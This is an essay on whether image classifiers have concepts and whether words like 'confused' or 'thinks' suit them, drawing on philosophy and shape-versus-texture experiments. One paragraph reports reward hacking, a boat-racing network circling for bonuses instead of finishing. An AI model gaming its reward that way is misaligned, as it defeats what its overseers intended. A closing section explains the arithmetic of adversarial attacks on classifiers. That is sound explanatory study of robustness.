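"Confused" has uses of both kinds. When Hendrycks and colleagues write that a model may confuse metal with sundials, a reader can replace the phrase with "gives the label 'sundial' to pictures of metal" and lose very little. Confusing the two, in this sense, contrasts with giving the right label, which the model often does. "The model is confused" describes a condition of the model itself and has no equally obvious replacement. Bender and Inie's argument therefore counts heavily against the second use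 and only lightly against the first.

Their preferred word, "error", also needs a contrast. Ashruf points out that when a program returns an absurd result, it has usually worked exactly as designed. The shovel label was an error only relative to what people wanted from the network. This is perhaps the critics' best case against "confused", because that word places the failure inside the machine, when the failure is a mismatch between the machine's output and someone's purpose.

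### One word with two meanings

Most words have several related meanings, a property linguists call polysemy. It is usually harmless, but LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that it often does harm in AI. A term such as "agent" or "reasoning" has both a narrow technical definition and a broad mental meaning. Investors and the public hear the broad meaning, and if anyone objects, the speaker can claim to have meant the narrow one. LaCroix and his co-authors call this "glosslighting", from "glossary" and "gaslight", and compare it to insinuation, where a speaker gets a message across without being officially committed to it.

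One of their examples is a well-known paper by Wei and colleagues on getting language models to write out intermediate steps before an answer. Its title includes the phrase "Elicits Reasoning", although the text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning.

When engineers say a classifier performs "inference", they mean that a trained network is run on a new input. LaCroix and colleagues suggest "executing a learned function once" as a plainer description. In ordinary English, to infer is to draw a conclusion from reasons. So an engineer who says a classifier performs inference thousands of times a second and a critic who denies that it infers anything can both be right. "Learning" also has a technical sense, in which it can mean only that a procedure updated the weights.

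The charge of strategic polysemy fits "confused" less well, because "the network was confused" has no accepted technical meaning for the speaker to fall back on. Someone who says it is more likely to be speaking loosely than exploiting a double meaning.

LaCroix and colleagues count such language as deceptive, even if nobody intends it to deceive, when the misunderstanding is foreseeable and researchers, companies and journalists gain from it. This makes the charge fairer to individuals but harder to limit, because almost any borrowed word will mislead someone. They try to limit it by looking at the audience: until the 1990s, they argue, such language circulated largely among experts who knew its limitations. But their own footnotes include a 1958 *New York Times* report of the Navy's expectation that the perceptron, an ancestor of today's image classifiers, would "walk, talk, see, write,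 reproduce itself and be conscious". Public misunderstanding therefore isn't new, although it is now on a much larger scale.

### Who made the decision

Another objection to mental words is that they obscure who is responsible. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) argues that "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to act on it. People choose the training data, the objective, the setting in which an organisation uses the system, and the threshold score above which an output counts.

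Suppose a face-matching program gives two photographs a score of 0.8. The program reports a match if the police force using it has set the threshold at 0.7, but not if the threshold is 0.9. The network produces the same score either way, so saying "the AI identified the suspect" credits the network with a result that depended on a threshold the police chose.

Brookings wants laws to reserve "decide" for people and institutions. A statute could name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it, the data sets and the thresholds, instead of saying "AI verifies identity". Verbs like "see" also make poor specifications. A buyer who orders a system that can "see an apple" has not specified the lighting, how often the system must be right, or which errors are tolerable, and so has little basis for holding the supplier accountable. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026)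 discuss generative AI in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, written for the privacy group EPIC. They say that describing these systems in human terms helps large technology companies control the debate about regulation, and they want people to describe the systems as products.

This is the critics' most practical argument, and it doesn't depend on whether classifiers have concepts. A bank clerk has concepts, but "the clerk refused the loan" can still leave out the manager who wrote the lending rules. Removing mental words is therefore not enough. "The system returned a match" contains no mental word, yet it names nobody. "Data is used in setting model weights", the replacement for "the model consumes data", also leaves out who collected the data and who set the weights. Changing "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT" does more, because it presents people as the ones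 acting.

### Whether a false word has to mislead

Even if classifiers apply no concepts, saying "the network thinks this is a shovel" need not mislead anyone. A false sentence misleads only if someone believes it, and people say that the sun rises without believing that it goes round the Earth. Literally false descriptions can also predict well, which is the basis of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who hears that the network "thinks ski pants go with shovels" will expect trouble with pictures of skiers, and may well be right. Some critics accept this. *The new ghosts in the machine* (2019) grants that human-like descriptions may be useful or harmless, and says the danger is in taking them literally.

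A further difficulty for the critics is that their own vocabulary includes metaphors and words first applied to people. "Computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations, and "learning" and "memory" described people long before they described machines. Brookings accepts the technical uses of "learning" and "memory" as legitimate. Ashruf says that AI is simply "crunching numbers", and admits that this is a metaphor too. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon preferred "complex information processing" to "artificial intelligence", but they still used mental words to explain their term. In the passage that Language Log's *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"* (2026) reproduces, they say it covers learning, problem solving and pattern recognition.

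LaCroix and colleagues reply that they don't object to metaphor itself. They cite reinforcement learning, where ideas from the psychology of behaviour inspired algorithms that later helped neuroscientists explain how certain brain cells signal errors in predicting reward. Words like "reward" worked well there because specialists in both fields knew the limits of the comparison. On this view, whether a word is suitable depends on what the audience will take it to mean. Hardly anyone now takes "computes" to mean that a person is doing arithmetic, but "recognises" still suggests that something knows what it is looking at. They add that scare quotes and footnotes don't excuse a writer who can foresee the misunderstanding and has another word available.

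This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the argument. The second claim no longer follows from the first without a premise about what listeners come to believe, and only experiments on readers can test that premise.

McDermott's original complaint holds without the extra premise, because begging the question lets researchers skip the work of showing that the word applies, even if no reader is misled. But it is unclear how they could show this. Bender and Inie write that even flawless performance of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent, which seems to rule out the route McDermott left open. In an encyclopedia entry, Bender criticises claims about what language models can do for lacking a theory of how those systems produce their outputs, which suggests another route. By that standard, a defender of "recognises" would have to show which features lead a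 classifier to its label, and that those features are related to what people mean by the label.

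## The case that classifiers have concepts and that mental words can be accurate

For Dennett, whether to credit a system with beliefs depends on whether doing so is a good way to predict what it will do. This holds "whatever its innards", in the words of a 1988 abstract that PsychTable's *Intentional Stance* reproduces, so he didn't share Bender's demand for a theory of how the system works.

Another way to defend using mental words for classifiers is to argue that classifiers form categories that serve some of the functions of concepts, even if those categories don't match ours. A person can accept either defence without the other. They might say that a network "thinks" a picture shows a shovel without holding that anything inside it corresponds to shovels, or believe that it has a category for shovels but refuse to call what it does thinking.

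### Beliefs as a way to predict

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways to predict behaviour. With the physical stance, one predicts from what a thing is made of, as a cook does with a pot left on the burner. With the design stance, one assumes that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, though the prediction may fail if someone fills the clock with liquid helium. With the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, and predicts that it will act on them.

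The intentional stance works well against a chess computer. Dennett writes that the computer won't take your knight because it knows that this would lead to losing its rook, and it doesn't want that. According to *Dennett's Ark* in the London Review of Books, people adopt the stance because it gives the right predictions and "none of the other stances would work so well".

Dennett argues that anything whose behaviour the strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer in the fullest sense of the word, so he doesn't regard its beliefs as a useful fiction. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him as saying that talk of beliefs and desires captures patterns that persist through physical variations that "might as well be considered random". Image classifiers do something a little like this, since the label usually stays "cat" when the camera moves slightly.

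His account of false beliefs also fits the Moon photograph well. He says false beliefs grow out of mostly true ones. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool is right that he seems to see one and that he is sitting in a bar. One could similarly say that "shovel" was a sensible conclusion from misleading evidence, because ResNet-50 believed that the picture contained dirt and something like ski pants, and that these go with shovels, as they often did in its training photographs.

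If so, "thinks" is a fair word for what happened, but "confused" is a poor one because the intentional stance supports it much less. Dennett's method starts by assuming perfect rationality and revises that assumption downwards where necessary. He says irrationality raises "particularly knotty problems of interpretation", which he sets aside.

But belief talk probably doesn't predict better than the alternatives here. "Dirt and ski pants raise the shovel score" gives the same predictions without mentioning beliefs. Even for chess, *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a blog post, suggests that it may be more productive to think of the computer as designed to simulate a player. Anyone with a classifier's weights can also run a copy to get the exact label for any picture, although this doesn't tell them in advance which kinds of picture it will mislabel.

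Unfamiliar pictures are another problem because, as *grokking the intentional stance* points out, predicting behaviour in new circumstances takes extra assumptions about how a system works inside. A belief that explains a classifier's labels on holiday photos may not predict its labels on altered pictures. Predicting those labels requires examining the classifier's internals.

### Thermostats

Dennett applies the strategy very widely. In his examples, clams believe there is danger about, cautious apple trees put off concluding that it is spring, and a thermostat turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough. He even includes lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to ground. If all of these count, saying that a classifier thinks tells us almost nothing about it. Dennett accepts a continuum, and in *The Intentional Stance* he holds that there is no "magic moment" at which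 a system becomes complex enough to be a real rational agent.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, argues that mental words are legitimate only if they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common. This "unity condition" excludes thermostats. A sea creature, for example, might wave its tentacles and bring them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical. One stimulus and one movement cover every case, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing.

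An animal might get food in many ways and respond to many different cues. The situations in which it acts share only that it can do something to get food, or that they resemble situations where it can, since the animal sometimes makes mistakes. Its movements share only that they tend to bring food. No simple mechanism covers just these cases, so saying that the animal "wants food and thinks this will get it" captures something that a description of the separate mechanisms would miss.

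Bennett's condition for animals can also be applied to classifiers. The pictures that ResNet-50 labels "shovel" share no particular pixel values. If what they share is that they show shovels, or resemble pictures that do, people have some reason to mention shovels when describing what the network responds to. If nearly all of them get the label because of a patch of brown texture, the network is more like the creature with the tentacles. Experiments can help show which is the case.

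The classifier does badly on the output side, whatever the experiments show, because all it ever does about shovels is return a label. Bennett treats the condition as a matter of degree, though some things don't meet it at all. A classifier probably ranks above a thermostat, but "thinks" is much easier to defend for a program that pursues the same end through many different moves.

### Holding people to the same standard

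Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors*, argues that many objections to comparing networks with people rest on an inflated view of human performance. He calls scoring non-humans against this view "anthropofabulation" and finds it in four common criticisms of neural networks. Psychologists have made similar mistakes when comparing apes with children. In some studies, the children sat on a caregiver's lap during the test, while the chimpanzees faced strangers behind Plexiglas.

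Critics object that image classifiers need far too much data. The full ImageNet collection has 14 million labelled pictures, whereas people can apparently learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Buckner replies that those people have already practised with other characters for years, and that critics undercount human examples in general. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, and the brain replays memories during sleep, so he estimates that an infant who plays with a new toy for ten minutes may get tens of thousands of training examples.

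At ten images a second, a child would take in 14 million images in about 390 hours, or roughly a month of waking life. But most of those images show the same few rooms, and hardly any come with a label. Buckner admits that deciding what to count is difficult. His reply makes the size of the gap uncertain but doesn't show that there is no gap.

Critics also point to adversarial examples, including pictures that look meaningless to people but that networks label with high confidence. Buckner objects that a person can say such a picture shows nothing in particular, while a classifier has to choose from its list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from a list too, participants could often guess which label a network had given. A person can also see that an inkblot looks like a duck without believing it is one. Buckner suggests that networks may capture what things look like but be unable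 to distinguish this from what they are.

If that is right, the network's answer is a reasonable choice of the label that the picture most resembles, and the network isn't confused about the picture. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, objects that the pictures in these experiments are a selected subset, in which human and machine responses still partly agree. Other alterations change a network's label without making the picture look more like the new label to people.

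Buckner responds to the charge that networks are opaque by arguing that people are opaque too. In experiments on "choice blindness", people choose one of several options, and the experimenter then distracts them and hands them a different one. Most readily explain why they picked it, often without noticing the switch. Buckner therefore distinguishes between wanting to know what actually caused a decision and wanting a justification for it. In a study of a program that played the video game *Frogger*, people preferred justifications modelled on human players' comments over more accurate accounts of what caused the program's moves.

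This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that people can directly observe the causes of their own decisions. It is less useful to a judge or a doctor, because an ordinary classifier gives no reasons at all. A person's stated reason may be wrong about the causes, but it uses terms that others share, so they can check whether it is a good reason and hold the person to it later.

The remaining criticism is that networks trained by reward collect the reward without solving the problem, which is called reward hacking. One network learned to play a boat-racing game by circling endlessly to collect bonuses, without finishing the race. Buckner compares it to people playing *Fallout 4*, some of whom spent twelve hours building and dismantling copper statues of a baseball player because this earned a few points each time. Designers respond by fixing the game, and nobody concludes that the players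 misunderstood it.

The comparison is partly fair, but those players could presumably have said what the game was meant to be about, whereas the boat network was trained only to increase its score. Few image classifiers learn from reward, but supervised ones can do something similar by using a feature such as dirt to lower their loss.

Buckner also distrusts the words "real" and "genuine" in these debates, because critics can keep making their definitions stricter. He cites researchers who deny that networks really learn because the networks can't formally demonstrate what they have learned, a standard by which children don't really learn to walk. Ashruf's requirement of experience, and perhaps consciousness, is open to a similar complaint, although he states it explicitly and isn't obviously making it stricter as he goes.

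Buckner is not trying to prove that networks are intelligent, and he sets aside whether they can combine ideas freely, apply what they have learned to radically different tasks, or tell causes from correlations. Those abilities matter a great deal if having a concept means being able to use a category across tasks. He rebuts some bad reasons for denying that networks think, but he gives little positive reason to say that they do.

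### Stand-ins for concepts

Boge thinks networks have something that, within limits, works like a concept. He begins with a modest idea of what concepts are, since a demanding one would exclude networks by definition. In an example he takes from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and a third dog always as a threat. The first dog seems to represent the individual dogs and the two roles separately, and to combine them in different ways.

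Another of Boge's examples is Alex, a parrot who could say whether two objects differed in colour or shape, even when the objects were new to him. On the account Boge draws on, having a concept of one colour requires at least a contrasting colour and two contrasting properties of another kind, such as two shapes, that can combine with the colours. A bird that had only learned to squawk at red things would therefore not have a concept of red.

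Boge defines a functional concept proxy relative to a set of tasks. A part of a network, or a pattern of activity in it, is a functional concept proxy if it plays the same causal role as a concept would in all of those tasks but fails to do so in at least one task outside the set. It is similar to a colleague who votes on your behalf at a meeting but doesn't take over the rest of your job.

Boge relies partly on experiments with a network that generates pictures. When researchers switched off units associated with trees, trees began to disappear from its pictures, so those units functioned partly as a concept of a tree would. But other units added greyish-violet smudges to bedrooms. Boge argues that no person would learn that smudges belong with beds the way pillows do. He concludes that the network had learned which patterns of pixels go together but had no concept of a bed.

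He also doubts that these proxies can grow as concepts do. A biology student may start out knowing almost nothing about epigenetics and gradually connect it to diabetes, antibiotics and much else. Ordinary training adjusts a network towards one fixed objective, which Boge thinks is too narrow to allow this kind of growth. He expects the case for concepts to strengthen as systems handle more kinds of input. Vision-language models already handle both images and text, so his doubts apply more clearly to plain image classifiers.

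One of Boge's referees asked whether an automatic door with an electric eye has a proxy for "person". Boge answered "presumably yes", because its makers built it that way. The door raises the same problem as the thermostat. Boge replies that deep networks are special because they develop proxies that nobody designed. That difference in origin is important, but it doesn't make the proxies any more like concepts.

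On Boge's view, we overstate what happens if we say "the network thinks this is a panda", or if we say "the network confused a panda with a gibbon" and mean that it had a concept of either. In his description, the network's activity came to correlate with certain patterns of pixels during training. When a slight alteration to the image changes the label, it destroys that correlation, "and that is all that happens".

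### The horse that really was smart

Clever Hans was a horse who appeared to do arithmetic by tapping his hoof, until an investigation found that he was picking up subtle cues from his trainer. Researchers use his name for networks that succeed by using features that won't work elsewhere. Boge calls the reverse case the Actually Smart Hans problem. A network may succeed because it has found a feature that holds up on new data but that people can't recognise and have no concept for.

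Suppose a network detects a disease in eye scans from a faint pattern that no doctor has described. If it had only learned to recognise one hospital's scanner, its accuracy would fall sharply at other hospitals. If it stays accurate everywhere, doctors have a good decision criterion that they can use only by running the network. People couldn't read the criterion, even if it were simple, because they lack the terms for it.

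Boge's evidence comes mostly from physics. In one study, researchers trained a network to sort simulated particle collisions and then removed the information about a particle's mass from the data. In the simpler of two cases, the network then did no better than guessing. It had evidently been using that information, though nobody had supplied mass as a separate quantity. Boge still denies that the network had the concept of mass, because it had no concept of particles scattering or decaying.

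In another study, a network learned to predict the motion of a pendulum. Of the three units in its narrowest layer, one tracked the strength of the spring in the physicists' equation, another tracked the damping that slows the motion, and the third did almost nothing. But the researchers could interpret the units only because they already knew which two quantities to compare them with. If a unit had tracked an unknown quantity, they would have had nothing to plot its activity against.

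These examples show that networks can find useful quantities without being told about them. None is a clear case of a network finding a quantity that people can't grasp, though Boge infers that this could easily happen. He adds that having only proxies makes the problem worse, because a system with real concepts could perhaps explain its discovery to us, while a network with only proxies would probably offer explanations that look like nonsense.

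### Concepts that people don't use

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more willing to say that networks learn concepts. He requires only that a learner can tell fairly well what a concept applies to and can perform the tasks that go with it. Both abilities come in degrees. He counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. "Smartphone" wasn't a human concept a century ago, so a concept that is non-human today may become human later.

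Freiesleben points out that a network could separate sweaters from shoes in several ways. It could use their overall shapes, or cues that people also use, such as laces. It could also use a fine texture typical of sweaters but ignored by people, or a background colour that happens to appear with sweaters in one collection of photographs. High accuracy on that collection wouldn't show which of these the network had learned.

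He thinks networks learn a mixture. Engineers often take a network trained on one set of pictures and adapt it to a new task with little extra data. This would hardly work if the network had learned only the quirks of the first set. Kim and colleagues found that the colour red affects whether a network labels something a fire engine, so networks use at least some of the features that people use. But their test needs example pictures of the concept, so it can't discover concepts people don't have.

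The evidence for non-human concepts comes from adversarial examples. If a change people can't see alters the label, the network must be relying on features people don't use. Ilyas and colleagues found that some of these features also help to label ordinary photographs correctly. Freiesleben speculates that there are probably many more useful non-human concepts than human ones, at least for prediction.

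He rejects the common idea that each concept sits in its own unit. He says part of a network represents a concept only if it is active when the concept applies and removing it takes away the abilities that go with the concept. In one well-known study, even the best-matching units overlapped by only about 30% with the regions of pictures where people had marked the concept, and the researchers counted anything above 4% as a match. Up to 37 units in one network matched "airplane". Removing a single unit reduced performance on the affected class by about 8% on average, and by 50% in one extreme case.

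If the 37 airplane units can substitute for each other, removing one would make little difference, but removing all of them might do a lot of harm. So Freiesleben isn't justified in inferring that removing all of them would probably do little harm. Such substitution would still support his main conclusion. If a network has a concept of an airplane, it is probably spread over many units, so failing to find a single airplane unit is no evidence that the concept is missing.

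Boge considers the idea of non-human concepts a stretch. He imagines a wanted criminal who gets past a police officer by wearing a tiny bit of make-up. We would wonder what was wrong with the officer, not conclude that the officer had an alien concept of the criminal's face. Similarly, he argues, a network whose label changes after a minute change to the image has probably just learned a correlation between pixels and labels rather than a non-human concept.

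For a classifier that only returns labels from one list, "feature" seems a better word than "concept". One could reply that human concepts track regularities too, and that a feature which works on new photographs is more than an accident of the training set. But the word "feature" already covers such regularities, so "concept" has to add something. The obvious candidate is use across tasks. Adapting a network to a new task provides some evidence of this, although engineers do the adapting and usually retrain the network in the process.

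If a network does have concepts of its own, though, calling it "confused" would often be wrong, since it might be consistently applying its own category to a picture that we would put in another. It still might not think, since people usually take thinking to include drawing conclusions and working through problems, as well as sorting things into categories.

### Lens flares

Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, argues that some of the features that classifiers respond to but people can't see may be artefacts, which arise from the interaction between real patterns in the world and the way a system processes them. This is a third possibility, besides the classifier responding to meaningless noise or having found something real.

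A lens flare is an artefact. If you photograph a street towards the sun, a bright streak may appear across the picture. You can use the streak to work out where the sun was and how bright it was, but there was no streak in the street. The streak's appearance depends on the lens and filters as well as the light. A program could learn to label pictures "sunny" from lens flares and be right nearly every time, even though streaks are not part of sunny weather.

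Buckner also gives an example from his own life. When he lived in Germany, the flickering sunlight in one forest on his cycling route reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. He had these auras nowhere else in Germany, so an aura was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, even though it was not a feature of the forest.

A feature can be real, rather than an artefact, even if people can't see it. Most people have three kinds of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, but many birds have four. Plumage that looks dull to us may therefore have striking contrasts for them, and those contrasts are as real as the ones we see.

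Buckner suggests telling the cases apart by training networks of different designs on the same data. A feature that appears in all of them is less likely to be an artefact of any one design. Adversarial examples made for one network do often fool others, which is some evidence that the features involved aren't artefacts. It isn't conclusive, because different networks may share the part of the design that causes the artefact, just as lens flares appear in pictures from many cameras. He also suggests looking at what changes when someone intervenes, since taking migraine medication, for example, does nothing to the trees.

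One difficulty is that what counts as an artefact depends on what someone wants from the picture. A fan counted 721 lens flares in J. J. Abrams's first *Star Trek* film, but Buckner doesn't count them as artefacts because Abrams wanted them there. Buckner thinks it possible, perhaps even likely, that features behind adversarial examples are artefacts, but he hasn't shown this for any particular feature. He points out that engineers have already found artefacts in networks that generate pictures. These were checkerboard patterns, which engineers traced to one step in the processing and learned to reduce.

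When someone mistakes a lens flare in *Star Trek* for a phaser beam, nobody would say the camera was confused. Similarly, if an artefact leads a classifier to label a panda "gibbon", "confused" is a better description of a person who trusts the label than of the network. This doesn't count against saying that the network thinks, because Buckner's visual system produced an artefact every time he rode through that forest, and he could still think about it.

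## What altered images show about the features classifiers use

Freiesleben's network that recognises sweaters by a background colour is hypothetical, but real systems have made mistakes of this kind. In Nautilus' *This Neural Net Hallucinates Sheep* (2018), the optics researcher Janelle Shane writes that Microsoft's Azure image-labelling service labelled every photograph of green, treeless hills it processed as containing sheep. She zoomed in on one of the pictures, inspected every speck and found no sheep.

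Many of the training photographs with grassy hills like these probably also had sheep in them, so the grass predicted the label. Researchers call a feature a shortcut when it predicts the label in the training data but isn't what people mean by the label. Dirt was probably also a shortcut for "shovel".

Shane also describes errors on images of animals without the grass. Sheep indoors were labeled as cats, sheep in someone's arms as dogs, and goats in trees as birds or giraffes. Shane was collecting funny mistakes, mostly with a different program called NeuralTalk2, so the examples don't show how often such errors happen. But they support Bender's point that a good score doesn't show that a program has a concept, since a program that responds to grass would do well on ordinary photographs of sheep in fields.

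In a controlled experiment, Malhotra and colleagues added a single pixel to each training picture that revealed the picture's category. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) reports that the networks learned to classify by that pixel and ignored everything else in the picture.

Researchers can easily separate grass and stray pixels from the object, but finding out which properties of the object itself a classifier uses is harder. They have argued about this for almost a decade.

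### Shape against colour

Children tend to apply a new word to other things of the same shape, rather than the same colour or texture. In *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tested whether Inception, one of the best classifiers of the time, had a similar tendency.

Researchers ran sets of three pictures through a network, for example a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo (a clamp for the strings), and compared the features it uses to compute its final scores. A trial counted for shape if the silver fork's features were closer to those of the black fork, and for colour if they were closer to those of the capo. Shape accounted for 68% of trials with photographs from a psychology laboratory and 97% with pictures that one of the researchers had found on the web.

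The strength of this shape bias varied greatly between networks of the same design trained from different random starting weights, even though their accuracy was nearly equal. So knowing a network's design and accuracy isn't enough to tell which features it uses.

Researchers at DeepMind found that the classifiers they tested relied more on shape than on colour, but their images could not show whether shape also mattered more than texture.

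### Shape against texture

In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) filled 40 silhouettes with the surface of something else, such as a teapot with the dimples of a golf ball or a camel with zebra stripes. They ran these through VGG-19, a 19-layer network. The texture's label scored higher than the shape's label in 23 pictures and lower in 17. The shape's label scored higher for 14 of the 20 man-made objects but only 3 of the 20 animals.

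Usually neither the shape label nor the texture label scored well. The top label matched the shape in five pictures and the texture in four. The top label for an aeroplane covered in otter fur was "hatchet".

The network did worse still on some pictures that people find easy. Its top choice was wrong for all 20 glass figurines and all 40 outline drawings, and it labelled a glass goose "web site". But its top five choices included the right label for half of 40 solid black silhouettes. Silhouettes have no texture, so the network must have been using shape in some way.

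Baker and colleagues suspected that the network used local shape, such as the curve of a handle, but not the way the parts fit together. They cut up six silhouettes that the network had labelled correctly and rearranged the pieces. The network's top five labels still included the right one for five of the six, while people who saw the rearranged silhouettes for one second named only 23%. They then gave the intact silhouettes sawtooth edges. People named 92% of these, and the network got none. Six pictures is a very small test, but the results for people and the network were nearly opposite.

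*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment on this question (CNNs are convolutional neural networks). The researchers made 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. ResNet-50 labelled an ordinary photograph of a cat "tabby cat" with a softmax score of 71%. When the same cat was repainted with the texture of elephant skin, the top label was "Indian elephant", with a score of 64%.

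Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people gave the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet and 22.1% for ResNet-50. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the pictures seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

The researchers also retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. The proportion of shape answers rose from 22% to 81%. So the original network had used texture because it was enough to do well on ordinary photographs, not because the network's design required it. A network that could only process patches of nine by nine pixels still had the right label among its top five for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 10% of repainted ones.

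### Why the tests disagree

Many researchers took these results to mean that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Work from 2025 and 2026 has revised that claim, partly because of problems with the cue-conflict pictures.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that style transfer copies colours and bits of outline along with the texture. It also repaints the background, so the texture fills the whole picture but the shape only part of it. The comparison with people may also have been unfair, because the human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which could have nudged them towards shape.

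*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) tested the effect of the background by removing the texture from everything except the object. This raised the shape scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on repainted pictures had raised scores on the original test. The shape score is therefore a poor measure of how a network works, because it can change this much when the network hasn't changed.

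Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one property at a time, rather than putting conflicting properties in the same picture, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed away fine surface detail to reduce texture, converted pictures to grey to remove colour, and cut pictures into tiles and shuffled them to disrupt shape. A three-by-three grid breaks up the overall outline, and a six-by-six grid breaks up the parts as well. Twenty people also labelled the pictures, seeing each one for a fifth of a second.

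| | Outline broken up | Parts broken up | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures with text | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost much more accuracy when images were broken into pieces than when their texture was reduced. This fits Baker and colleagues' idea that networks use local shape. Their rearranged silhouettes presumably kept pieces large enough to be useful, as the three-by-three grid does.

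By Burgert and colleagues' own measures, the smoothing removed only about half of the texture, so the 80% in the texture column doesn't show how accurate the network would be with none. Shuffling tiles also creates edges that weren't in the photograph. But when the researchers removed two properties at once, accuracy was higher with only shape left than with only texture left.

The features a network relies on also depend on its training images. Burgert and colleagues found that networks of the same design relied more on texture when trained on aerial and satellite images, and more on colour when trained on medical images. This makes sense, since farmland has no characteristic outline and doctors use colour to diagnose skin conditions.

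Kim, Lee and colleagues found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) that many cue-conflict pictures don't show their shape and texture clearly. When all 1,000 ImageNet labels were allowed, the networks' labels matched the shape in 4% of the pictures on average, and the texture in 21%. Reporting only the ratio of shape matches to texture matches hides these low rates, because a network that gets the shape right in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% receives the same score as one that gets 80% and 20%.

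Their own test uses pure shapes from ten categories that people recognise by shape, such as hourglasses, and pure textures from ten that people recognise by texture, such as strawberries. A network scores 1 divided by the rank it gives the right label, so ranking it second scores 1/2. For ResNet-50, texture's share of the total score was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict pictures. The 0.49 depends on the choice of categories and would presumably fall if the textures were harder to recognise.

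These tests measure different things, and their results can all be true of the same network. Someone who reads English and French equally well might always read the English line on a bilingual sign, but read the French line easily when the English is covered. The cue-conflict test is like asking which line they read. Burgert and colleagues' test is like covering one line, and Kim and colleagues' test is like showing each language on its own.

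### Shape in current models

AlexNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-50 are more than ten years old, so the results from 2017 and 2018 are mainly of historical interest. Many newer networks use shape more, especially those trained on images paired with text. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in every version they tested of DINOv2 and of OpenCLIP, which is trained on captioned images. In the table above, CLIP's figures are within about three percentage points of people's in every column.

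Training still affects how much a network relies on texture or shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard networks mostly followed texture on a new set of conflict pictures, while networks guided by language during training shifted clearly towards shape. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) reports a similar shift in networks whose training pictures were modelled on the way human vision develops.

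This weakens one argument against crediting classifiers with concepts. In 2018 a critic could fairly say that a patch of grey skin was often enough for a classifier to answer "elephant", so it resembled Bennett's sea creature, whose behaviour a single stimulus explains. No single property explains CLIP's labels, since CLIP keeps most of its accuracy when any one property is weakened. Although CLIP and people lose similar amounts of accuracy, they may not use the same features. CLIP could be adding up many local cues that people never use.

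### How tiny changes add up

People can see all the alterations described so far. An adversarial example is an input built to make a classifier give a wrong label, often through a change people barely notice, as when a classifier labeled the altered panda image "gibbon".

To see how this can work, take a grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a value between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a classifier that only has to choose between "cat" and "dog". It computes a weighted sum of the 10,000 pixels, and a higher total favours "dog". Suppose that each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and that the total for this picture is −2.5. The softmax score for "dog" is then

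$$\frac{1}{1+e^{2.5}} \approx 0.08.$$

Now brighten every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05, and darken every pixel that has a negative weight by 0.05. Each change raises the total by only 0.0005, but there are 10,000 of them:

$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.05 = 5.$$

The total is now 2.5, and the score for "dog" has gone from about 8% to about 92%.

Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out. They would typically shift the total by about 0.05, a hundred times less, because the sum of random ups and downs grows only with the square root of their number. This is why a classifier can work despite ordinary camera noise and still fail on a deliberately designed change.

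Larger pictures make the attack easier. With 150,528 inputs and weights of the same size, changing each input by about 0.0033 would be enough. That is less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

A ReLU network reduces to a single weighted sum for any given activation pattern, so the same arithmetic applies as long as the change doesn't switch many units on or off. An attacker works out which way to move each pixel with the same calculus that training uses to adjust the weights, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the picture instead.

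The arithmetic does not show what all those small weights respond to. They could be accidents of training or reflect real patterns spread thinly across the picture.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

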